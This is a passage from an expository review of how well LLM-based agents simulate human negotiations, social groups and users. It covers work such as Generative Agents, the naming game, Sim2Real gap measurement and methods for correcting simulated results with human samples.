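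### What carries over to real negotiations

Simulated negotiations resemble human ones most closely in their moves. The agents open with a position, compromise, plead, bluff and occasionally press for too much, and they take about as many turns as people. A developer can use such dialogues to train a model to recognise a counteroffer or a threat, much as the RENOVI classifier was trained on synthetic dialogues to detect rudeness. Total gains sometimes match too, though the chip game shows that this can happen for the wrong reasons.

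The price, the chance of a deal and the effect of a strong or weak position do not carry over reliably from simulated negotiations to human ones, yet advice depends on them. A person who asks whether to hold out for another $3,000 needs to know how often real buyers give way. Judging by the simulated buyers of this house, the seller should accept the minimum. The fall in deals that Hua and colleagues found after rude remarks may not carry over either.

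Personas given to agents only partly reproduce the effects of human personality. Competitive agents get better prices than altruistic ones, as expected, but the traits that matter most in models are not those that matter most in people. An agent instructed to be warm can also stay warm when its opponent is hostile, whereas a person's manner changes in response. Vaccaro and Curhan see this as an advantage because it helps researchers study the effect of warmth alone, but it is a flaw in dialogue meant to show how people treat each other.

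Vaccaro and Curhan recommend treating negotiations between agents as informative about human ones but not interchangeable with them. Researchers would run many simulated negotiations and a smaller number with people, then use the difference to correct the simulated results. If simulated sales of a house average $226,000 and people with the same instructions average $230,000, researchers would add $4,000 to the simulated prices. They would have to measure the difference again for a desperate seller, because GPT-4o-mini's price did not change when the seller's position changed and a real seller's probably would.

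## Simulated groups and societies compared with human ones

In most simulated conversations, the program gives two agents a background, they talk, and the next pair knows nothing about what they said. Colleagues and neighbours, by contrast, remember what someone said last week and repeat it to others. A developer who wants dialogues between two colleagues who have already fallen out can let a group of agents meet repeatedly and remember their earlier conversations.

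In simulated groups, news can reach agents who were not there when it was first shared. Agents acquire reputations because others discuss them in their absence, and the group may develop habits that are not in any prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this emergent interaction, as opposed to role-based interaction.

Small errors also grow in a group. Suppose one person starts with some news, and in every round of conversations, half the people who know it each tell one new person. After six rounds, about 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 people know it. If simulated people are slightly more talkative and 60% of them pass the news on, about 1.6⁶ ≈ 17 people know it, almost 50% more. Someone who read the conversations one at a time would hardly notice the difference between 50% and 60% passing it on.

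### Generative Agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known simulation of this kind. Its 25 agents, all run by GPT-3.5, live in Smallville, a video-game town with a café, a college and a pharmacy. Each agent starts with a paragraph about its job, family and opinion of the neighbours.

Everything an agent perceives or does goes into its *memory stream*, a list of plain sentences with time stamps. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program scores every memory for its use in the current situation:

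score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last used the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it stores the memory, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and puts the memories with the highest scores into the prompt. The rescaling always gives the memory that has gone unused for longest a recency of 0, even if it is only two days old. An old promise is therefore retrieved only if it is important or closely related to what is happening.

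When the importance of recent events adds up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the agent *reflects*:

1. The model reads the 100 latest memories and writes three questions that they could answer.
2. The program retrieves the memories that bear on each question.
3. The model draws conclusions from them and notes which memories support each one.
4. The conclusions go into the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

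Without reflection, a student called Klaus would choose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he only meets in passing, but with it he chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Each agent also *plans* its day in five to eight items, which the model breaks down into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. An agent changes its plan when it notices something worth reacting to, such as a burning breakfast or a friend to talk to.

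Park and colleagues describe conversations in which each line depends on the speaker's own memories of the other person. But Zhou and colleagues found that the initial code used script mode, in which a single model writes both sides of a conversation. Some of the news in Smallville may therefore have come up in conversation because the model had access to both characters' thoughts.

### Believable to whom

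To test the agents, Park and colleagues interviewed them with questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" One hundred raters watched a replay of an agent's life and ranked five answers to each question by how believable they were. Four answers came from versions of the agent with different amounts of its memory, and a crowd worker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth.

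The full agent had the highest rating, 29.9. The crowd workers got 23.0, not significantly more than the 21.2 for an agent without any memory. If the raters had been judging how closely an answer matched what a person would say, the human-written answers should have scored much higher. The raters seem to have rewarded detail and consistency, which a program can easily supply if it has a searchable record of its experiences. The residents were also invented, so there was no real person's behaviour to compare theirs with.

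Park and colleagues also let the town run for two days. At the start, only one agent, Isabella, knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and eight knew about a neighbour's campaign for mayor. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the number who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222. For every agent who claimed to know about the party or the campaign, Park and colleagues found the conversation in which the agent had heard about it, so the agents did pass the news on. It is unknown whether 25 people in a real town would have done so as quickly.

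Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the other seven, three had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. This resembles human behavior, but it would also happen if the planning step had left out the invitation.

Reputation worked less well, at least in the printed examples. A shopkeeper named Tom says in one conversation that the candidate for mayor is out of touch with the community, but in another he praises the candidate's hard work there. The examples may come from different runs, and real people do adjust their opinions to suit whoever they are with. But a developer who wants dialogues in which a bad reputation has consequences would have to check that the agents' opinions last from one conversation to the next.

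The agents in Smallville were also too polite, and memory made this worse. Other agents suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a networking event. Neither idea fitted her character, but she rarely refused. Because her agreement went into her memory, it affected more than a single conversation, and she later said she was very interested in literature.

The agents also had trouble with local customs. Some walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dorm because they had learned from their training text that dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people, and nobody had told them that this one did not. Newcomers to an office make similar mistakes, but they notice the reaction and learn.

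### Simulating 1,052 real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated real people so they could check the results. Their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes), a personality test, five economic games for real money and five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks. The second round matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and a simulation can't be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do.

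For each participant, the model then received some information about them and answered the same questions in their place, without seeing their answers to those questions.

| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the most common answer every time) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A short paragraph the person had written | 59.7% | 75% |
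| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always picking the most common answer already gets 75%, so the 92% means that the interview and survey together closed two thirds of the gap between guessing with no information about a person and predicting them as well as they predict themselves.

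The second row is the most relevant to simulated dialogue. Most developers give their agents a persona close to this short paragraph about someone's background and personality, which was hardly better than no information. The interviews could be much shorter than two hours, since removing a random 80% of the transcript only lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. A developer could therefore interview a few dozen people for under half an hour each and probably get better personas than by having a model invent thousands.

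The simulations predicted personality well, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.95 for the participants' own retest. They did badly in economic games, such as deciding how much money to trust to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed by 0.21. The simulated players favoured the most profitable choices too strongly, and the interviews did not help. The chip traders that GPT-4o played were too generous instead, so a developer cannot correct for such errors without knowing how the particular model behaves.

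In the five experiments, simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, so the simulations were a good guide to which effects were large and which were small. But the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the effect size, so someone who planned a study from these simulations would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24). The damage that rude remarks did in Hua and colleagues' negotiations could be exaggerated in the same way.

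### Why good answers do not make a good conversation

Everyone in this study, real or simulated, answered alone. No two participants talked to each other, and neither did their simulations.

Whether two people agree about a subject depends on both their views, and the simulation predicts both less accurately than it predicts one. If the errors are independent, it gets both answers right in 0.728² ≈ 53% of cases, while the participants' own retest would get both right in 0.795² ≈ 63%. The simulated attitudes also follow political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. In a simulated dinner conversation, a liberal aunt and a conservative nephew would therefore disagree more predictably than in real life.

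A conversation also involves decisions that no questionnaire covers, such as whether to raise a subject, concede a point or take offence. A person may tell an interviewer that they always speak up at work and then say nothing when the boss is wrong. Of the study's tests, the economic games come closest to dealing with another person, and these are the ones where knowing more about the participants made no difference. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

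They also warn that agents can predict individuals accurately and still misrepresent the population. Even with the interview and survey, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, with a standard deviation 87% as large. A group built from such agents would contain too few people with unusual views, and these are often the people who start an argument or change a group's mind.

### How agents agree on a name

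Groups of agents can develop habits that none of them had to begin with. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with the *naming game*, which researchers have also played with people. In the standard version, 24 agents play as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five games. The record contains both players' choices and the points the agent won or lost.
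3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, and the program picks another pair.

No agent has information that it belongs to a group, and the group gets no reward for agreeing. At first, most games fail. An agent whose choice succeeds nearly always repeats it, and one whose choice fails usually switches, so a letter that happens to do well spreads. With three of the four models, all 24 agents were using the same letter within 15 rounds. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

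Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. With the whole alphabet to choose from, every group settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. But a group could also develop a preference that its members didn't start with. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of their first games, which is not significantly different from chance. The bias appeared after two failures in a row. An agent that had just played Q against M switched to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had just played M against Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, 56% of choices were M. Agents then met M more often, which made M more successful, until everyone used it.

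A developer who tested such an agent in a first conversation would find nothing wrong. Simulated colleagues who remember each other could similarly drift towards the same greeting or the same way of ending a quarrel, even if each agent's first conversations were varied.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a group abandons a convention. Once every agent was using the same letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. In a comparable laboratory experiment with people, a group changed its convention when the committed minority reached about 25%. Among the LLM agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. For Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48 was enough, while Llama 2 groups changed only with a majority of 16 out of 24. Groups based on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker letter even when no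 committed agents were added.

Like people, these agents form conventions that a determined minority can overturn. But the size of the minority needed, which matters to anyone studying real groups, depends more on the choice of model than on any social factor. Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and they call for tests of whether human groups develop the same kind of collective bias. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have different thresholds, but the problem remains unless those thresholds match each other and those of human groups.

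Letters are a very simple kind of norm. Ren and colleagues' CRSEC study looked at richer norms in a society of generative agents, including how they spread between agents and enter the agents' plans. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, report that the study's evidence of realism consists of judges' opinions and comparisons with well-known social patterns. The study shows that agents can adopt norms from each other, but not that they adopt the ones a human group would. The model's training data also covers most human norms, so a norm that seems to emerge among the agents may come from that data, a problem that arbitrary letters largely avoid.

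### Whether anyone can validate a simulated society

Larooij and Törnberg compare simulations with LLM agents to *agent-based models*, which social scientists have built since the 1970s. In these models, each agent follows a few simple rules, and the researcher observes what happens to the group. Critics mainly objected that the rules were too crude to represent people and that almost any model could be adjusted to fit almost any data. LLM agents address the first objection because they can talk and remember, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that using LLMs makes the second problem worse.

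The older models show that a simulation can reproduce a real pattern and still be wrong about its cause. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, neighbourhoods divide by race, as in real cities, because households dislike living near the other group. The model leaves out structural racism and redlining (the refusal of loans in certain districts). LLM simulations are harder to check than Schelling's model because nobody can read the rules an LLM follows, and the same prompt can give different results. The LLM's training data may also include the outcome being simulated. For instance, agents playing the countries in a historical war may form the right alliances because the LLM was trained on accounts of that war.

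Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents interact and are supposed to behave like people. The main evidence included the opinions of human or LLM judges in 12 studies, resemblance to a well-known social pattern in 14, and comparison with data from people in 12. Some studies used more than one type of evidence, but 15 of the 35 relied entirely on subjective judgement.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They list five problems with these simulations: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to please, humanlike results produced in ways that are not humanlike, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five solvable and think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility is worse than following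 up a false one. Their best evidence is a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments with American participants. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the effects.

LLM agents can also vary too little in their choices, as one game shows. Two players each pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra points. If you expect your opponent to pick 20, you should pick 19, but if your opponent reasons the same way, 18 is better, and so on. The median human choice is 17, with a wide spread, because people follow this reasoning to different depths. The models nearly always chose 19 or 20.

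These two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they largely discuss different kinds of research. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) separates simulations in which agents interact from studies that give LLMs surveys or laboratory experiments. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only the first kind and excluded studies whose agents never affect each other. Most of the successes that Anthis and colleagues report come from the second kind. Predicting how the average person responds to a message is a real achievement, but it does not answer the objection that nobody has shown simulated groups to behave like human ones.

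To reduce the model's tendency to please, Anthis and colleagues recommend asking it to predict as an expert what people would do instead of playing a person. This remedy also has limited use for dialogue, because it produces a forecast, such as that 30% of buyers would refuse, rather than a conversation. A developer could use the forecast to decide how many simulated buyers should refuse, but it may be wrong. Rai and colleagues' models, for example, predicted more punishment for norm violations than people did.

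Describing how people behave and behaving like them are separate abilities for an LLM. *Bias Cascade* (2026) points out that models may describe the right distribution of responses but fail to produce it over repeated calls. It also starts from the unsolved puzzle of why models whose social knowledge agrees with people's still fail to reproduce group-level experimental effects.

In comparisons with human groups, agent groups often show the right tendency at the wrong strength. In OASIS, a social media simulation that Larooij and Törnberg include in their review, agents followed an initial like or dislike of a comment more strongly than people on Reddit do. The failure was more drastic in Andric's five-party negotiations from 2026, nearly all of which ended the same way. The causes may also lie outside the conversations. *Bias Cascade* notes that the order in which agents act and the information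 they see may influence the outcome more than what they say to each other. In Smallville, for example, news of the party spread from a café that many agents visited, so a different layout might have changed the number of guests more than a better language model would.

### Using simulated groups for dialogue data

Simulated dialogue is easier to check against reality than a simulation of a whole society used to choose a policy. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) observes that nobody can check a forecast about a policy that is never adopted. Colleagues talk every day, however, and a developer can record some of their conversations with permission and compare them with the simulated ones.

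The standard of proof should also depend on the purpose. Larooij and Törnberg use the term *operational validity* for whether a model's output is accurate enough for its intended use. If the purpose is to teach an assistant to recognise that a remark refers to an earlier quarrel, Smallville's method is probably good enough. Its memory stream supplies an earlier simulated conversation for the remark to refer to, whereas a model writing a single scene would have to invent one. The developer should write the lines in agents mode, so that a character refers only to things it has heard.

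An assistant that tells its user how colleagues will react would also have to know how fast gossip travels in an office, how long people hold a grudge, and how many colleagues have to object before a team changes its habits. Results from the naming game suggest that this last number could depend on the model, and Isabella's new love of literature suggests that simulated colleagues give in too soon. Advice based on such a simulation might encourage someone to challenge an office custom alone when they would actually need a quarter of the office on their side.

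Memory also makes the conversations in a set depend on each other, so 1,000 dialogues produced by 25 agents over a simulated month are not 1,000 independent examples. An odd turn on the second day can affect everything after it. Simulating ten separate towns with 100 dialogues each would show whether a habit appears every time or only happened once, but not whether people share it, since the same model would run all ten. Comparing dialogues from the first and last days would show whether the agents have become more alike. If they have, a developer can clear their memories more often.

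The result about interviews is probably the most useful for everyday practice. Simulating invented characters' lives together for longer gives them more to talk about, but their memories are still made up by a model. Twenty-five short interviews with office workers would give the agents real experiences to remember, such as an argument about holiday dates or a manager who never answers email.

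## Measuring how far simulated speakers are from real ones

The most direct way to check a simulated speaker is to compare it with people in the same situation. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and the world it represents the *Sim2Real gap*. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures this gap for simulated customers by giving 451 people and 31 models the same tasks.

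The 165 tasks come from τ-bench, a test for AI customer-service agents. Each task describes a customer with a request, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle or returning an order. An AI agent tries to help by looking up records and following the company's rules. Normally a language model plays the customer. In this study, people recruited online also played the customer, with the same instructions and the same agent (GPT-5.2), and then answered a survey. Three people did each task, so the researchers could also compare people with each other.

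All of these customers were talking to a machine. People may be blunter with a program than with a shop assistant or a professor, so the results may not apply to conversations between people. The participants were also role-playing from written instructions and had no real flights at stake.

### Six scores and an index

Four of the study's scores concern behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. Each combines several simple measures, such as the share of turns with a polite word. For each measure, the researchers compare the model's value *M* with the human value *H* by the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

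Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7.

The coefficient depends only on the ratio of the two values. A model that does something twice as often as people scores 67, whether that means 2% instead of 1% or 80% instead of 40%. A model that never does something people do in 1% of turns scores 0, so rare habits count as much as common ones. Most of the measures are averages, so if half of people are very polite and half are curt, a model that is moderately polite in every conversation can score 100.

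The fifth score is based on a *calibration error*, which shows whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate

E = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where *n_b* is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the two *p* values are the agent's success rates. Suppose there were only two groups of equal size. If the agent succeeds with 90% of simulated and 80% of human customers on the easy tasks, and with 60% and 40% on the hard ones, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

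The sixth score compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent afterwards. The index is the unweighted average of all six scores, with the calibration error converted to 100 × (1 − E). Comparing one group of people with another gives an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. About 7 of the 16.7 points between them come from communication style and 4 from the ratings, while the calibration error accounts for less than one. A developer who only needs realistic success rates might therefore use DeepSeek as a simulated customer, but one who needs realistic wording should not. The index alone does not show this difference, so the researchers recommend reporting its parts separately.

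The researchers kept only the participants' conversations that GPT-5 accepted as good role-play, which may have made the human sample a little too uniform. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject the odder ones, the real gap between simulated and human speakers is wider than the index suggests.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

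In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked which order it was, the person replied "I am not sure". GPT-4o answered the same initial request in full sentences, said immediately that it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

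In another, the agent had pulled up the wrong flight booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach or made an alternative request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These rates cover all turns, not only those after a mistake, so they do not measure how customers respond to a particular error. The booking example does show such a response, but the researchers picked it as an illustration.

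The simulators erred in different directions. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like a user, sounded unsure in 3.0%. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and gave almost twice as many names, numbers and codes per turn as people did.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones, so they make an agent look better than it is. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers but with up to 77.8% of the simulated ones. Simulated customers also give higher ratings: GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale's length. Automatic success counts are unreliable too, because the customers themselves considered successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marks as failures. A team that compares outcomes therefore has to ask the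 participants whether they considered the conversation successful.

### Comparing the whole range of users

Averages cannot show whether a simulator covers the different kinds of people who use a system. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the whole range for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, summarised what each user wanted, and had every simulator pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. The comparison then had three steps:

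1. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers.
2. An embedding model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, and a program sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compared *P*(*c*), the share of real conversations in cluster *c*, with *Q*(*c*), the share of simulated ones.

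The Kullback–Leibler divergence from *P* to *Q* is large when the simulator misses things that real users do, and the divergence from *Q* to *P* is large when the simulator does things that real users don't. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error by measuring how far *P* and *Q* each are from their average, and it is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical.

When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all simulators looked close to real users, because both were talking about the same subjects. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they showed 15 people three descriptions at a time, two of them from the same cluster. The participants picked the odd one out in 86.7% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

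| Simulated user | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
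| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 mixed | 0.346 | 0.572 |

The first row shows the distance between two groups of real users, and every simulator is much farther from real users than that. A simple classifier given only the embedded descriptions distinguished real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at asking for alternatives and pointing out errors, but it failed to imitate terse, commanding users and used too many greetings and thanks.

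The mixed rows come from choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. This can help when each covers behaviour that the other misses. Mixing the two best simulators for coding lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, which closes only about 9% of the distance to the real users in the first row. Some mixtures did worse than their better member, and Gemma mixed with Claude Haiku did worse than Gemma alone. Many simulators behave much like each other, so using several models does not guarantee a wider range of users.

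The rankings in this study hardly match those in the customer-service study. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the best simulators here, but it scored 61.7 on the customer-service index, well below the 69.5 of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much older model. A version of HumanLM, another model trained on real users, nearly matches Gemini in coding here but came last in customer service with 46.9. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. A τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions, which small trained models do badly, while a WildChat user only has a general goal. UserLM-8B also has an advantage in this test because it was trained on WildChat. A team that wants to simulate conversations with a boss cannot use either ranking to pick a simulator.

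### Why a stronger model can be a worse stand-in

In the customer-service study, stronger models were reliably better simulators only within the GPT series. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku. A likely reason is that post-training teaches models to give better answers than real people often give.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares *base models*, which have only gone through pretraining, with post-trained versions of the same models. It uses records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measures the probability each model gave to the choices they made. The post-trained versions nearly always predicted those choices less well. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the drop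 from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving.

These are small effects, and most of the experiments have little to do with conversation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies settings closer to conversation. It compares base models with their post-trained versions, in 120 pairs, on how well they predict people's decisions, such as whether to accept an offer. The data are 10,050 decisions from bargaining, persuasion, price negotiations and repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. In further tests on bargaining and price negotiations, telling the models to be selfish or emotional made almost no difference to this result.

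The post-trained models did better when there was no history, winning by about 4 to 1 on games played only once and by about 2 to 1 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-trained models predict what people approve of, which works until the players have given each other reasons to retaliate or return a favour. If so, their predictions would be least accurate in the middle of a quarrel. The people in these games were playing against LLMs, mostly without knowing it, so applying the results to conversation between humans is again an inference. A model that predicts the next decision well may also be poor at writing the conversation that leads up to it.

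Other results favour stronger models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, had 45 models predict how groups of people answered multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U))

where *P* is the human distribution of answers, *Q* is the model's prediction, *U* gives every answer the same probability, and *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences. (In practice, the researchers average the denominator over each dataset.) If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 90 to 10, *d* is 0.2 for both the prediction and the even split, so the model scores 0. Being too sure of the right answer is then no better than having no idea.

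The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Larger models did better, and across eight models the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options means a split of roughly 76 to 24. Reactions in conversation, such as whether a boss grants a request or a colleague takes offence, are often less certain than that.

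Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so SimBench measures forecasting rather than role-play. Its results support using a strong model for forecasts, but not for role-play.

Extra reasoning before answering did not help on SimBench. But Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that it made models more like people in a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to name the biased one after 2 to 15 tries. With extended reasoning, eight models lost 10.9 percentage points less through misreading their evidence, and they weighed it more as people do. Their choices of which button to try next improved by only 3.0 points and remained worse than people's.

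How close people come to the best possible play may explain these results. In the button game, people succeed about 61% of the time and a perfect player 67.8%, so a model that reasons better also gets closer to people. In a negotiation, people are often further from the ideal, and reasoning did not make the endings of Andric's simulations more realistic. Reasoning helped least with the choice of buttons, which may be the part of the game most like conversation, where people also have to decide what to ask next.

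### Models trained to speak as users

One remedy is to train a model to write the user's side. *Flipping the Dialogue* trained UserLM-8B on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict each user message from a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. The model also learned when to end the conversation. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a post-trained one.

On a different collection of chats, UserLM-8B had a *perplexity* of 7.4, meaning its uncertainty about each next piece of text was equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely options. The best comparison model scored 20.8. UserLM-8B's opening messages were about as varied as those of real users, scoring 94.6% on a measure of differences in wording, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o.

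When UserLM-8B replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the simulated user, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The researchers consider the lower rate more realistic, and it may be, but a simulator's own errors can also make an assistant fail. In the customer-service study, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the service agent, and the customer-service agent did worse with it than with people. Only a comparison with people on the same problems could show which rate is closer to what real users would get.

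Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, argue that imitating wording teaches a model the wrong thing. It may learn that a user likes emojis but miss that the user distrusts the government. They therefore trained a model to state the user's probable beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating before writing a reply, and rewarded it when these matched the user's real reply. On six collections of comments, reviews, emails and chats, an LLM judge scored how well the model's replies agreed with the real ones. The model scored only 13.2 out of 100, though this was on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative. Training by plain imitation lowered the original model's score from 9.5 to 6.5.

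Wu and colleagues also had 111 people reply to a Reddit post and then read simulated versions of their reply. 55.9% called HumanLM's version mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. This is better evidence than the judge's score, but it covers only a single reply to a post, not a back-and-forth conversation.

Both methods need many real messages. They can help a team building a chatbot with access to public chat records, but nobody has a similar collection of conversations between employees and their managers. Some of what the trained models learn from chatbot users might carry over to these conversations, such as that people write briefly and don't explain everything at once. Suh and colleagues found that such a simulator trains better assistants, which suggests that even a partial carry-over is useful.

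### Personas taken from real people

An easier remedy is to describe real people in the prompt, but its effect depends on how much the description contains. Binz and colleagues added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The predictions changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that interviews help but such facts barely do.

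Describing the general faults of simulators in the prompt can make a simulation less realistic. In the customer-service study, GPT-5-mini was prompted to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt may exist, but a team would need human data to recognise it.

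### Correcting the results with a small human sample

A team can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its results, as Vaccaro and Curhan recommend for negotiations. Statisticians call one such method *prediction-powered inference*. Let *f* be the simulated result for a scene and *y* the result when people play the same scene. With *N* simulated scenes, of which people also play *n*, the corrected average is

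θ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

Suppose simulated employees get the raise they ask for in 80% of 2,000 scenes. In the 100 scenes that people also play, the simulated employees succeed 82% of the time and the people 45%. The corrected rate is 80 + (45 − 82) = 43%.

People alone would have given 45%, so the simulation has to justify its place by making the estimate more precise. With the best weighting and a very large number of simulated scenes, *n* people are worth as much as

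n / (1 − ρ²)

people without a simulation, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human results across scenes. If ρ is 0.9, 100 people do the work of 526. If it is 0.3, they do the work of 110, and the simulation was hardly worth running. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount can be very useful here, because the correction removes a constant error. One that is right on average but wrong about which requests succeed is useless.

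The scenes that people play have to be a random sample of the scenes the result is meant to cover. If people play only friendly scenes, the correction will be wrong for hostile ones.

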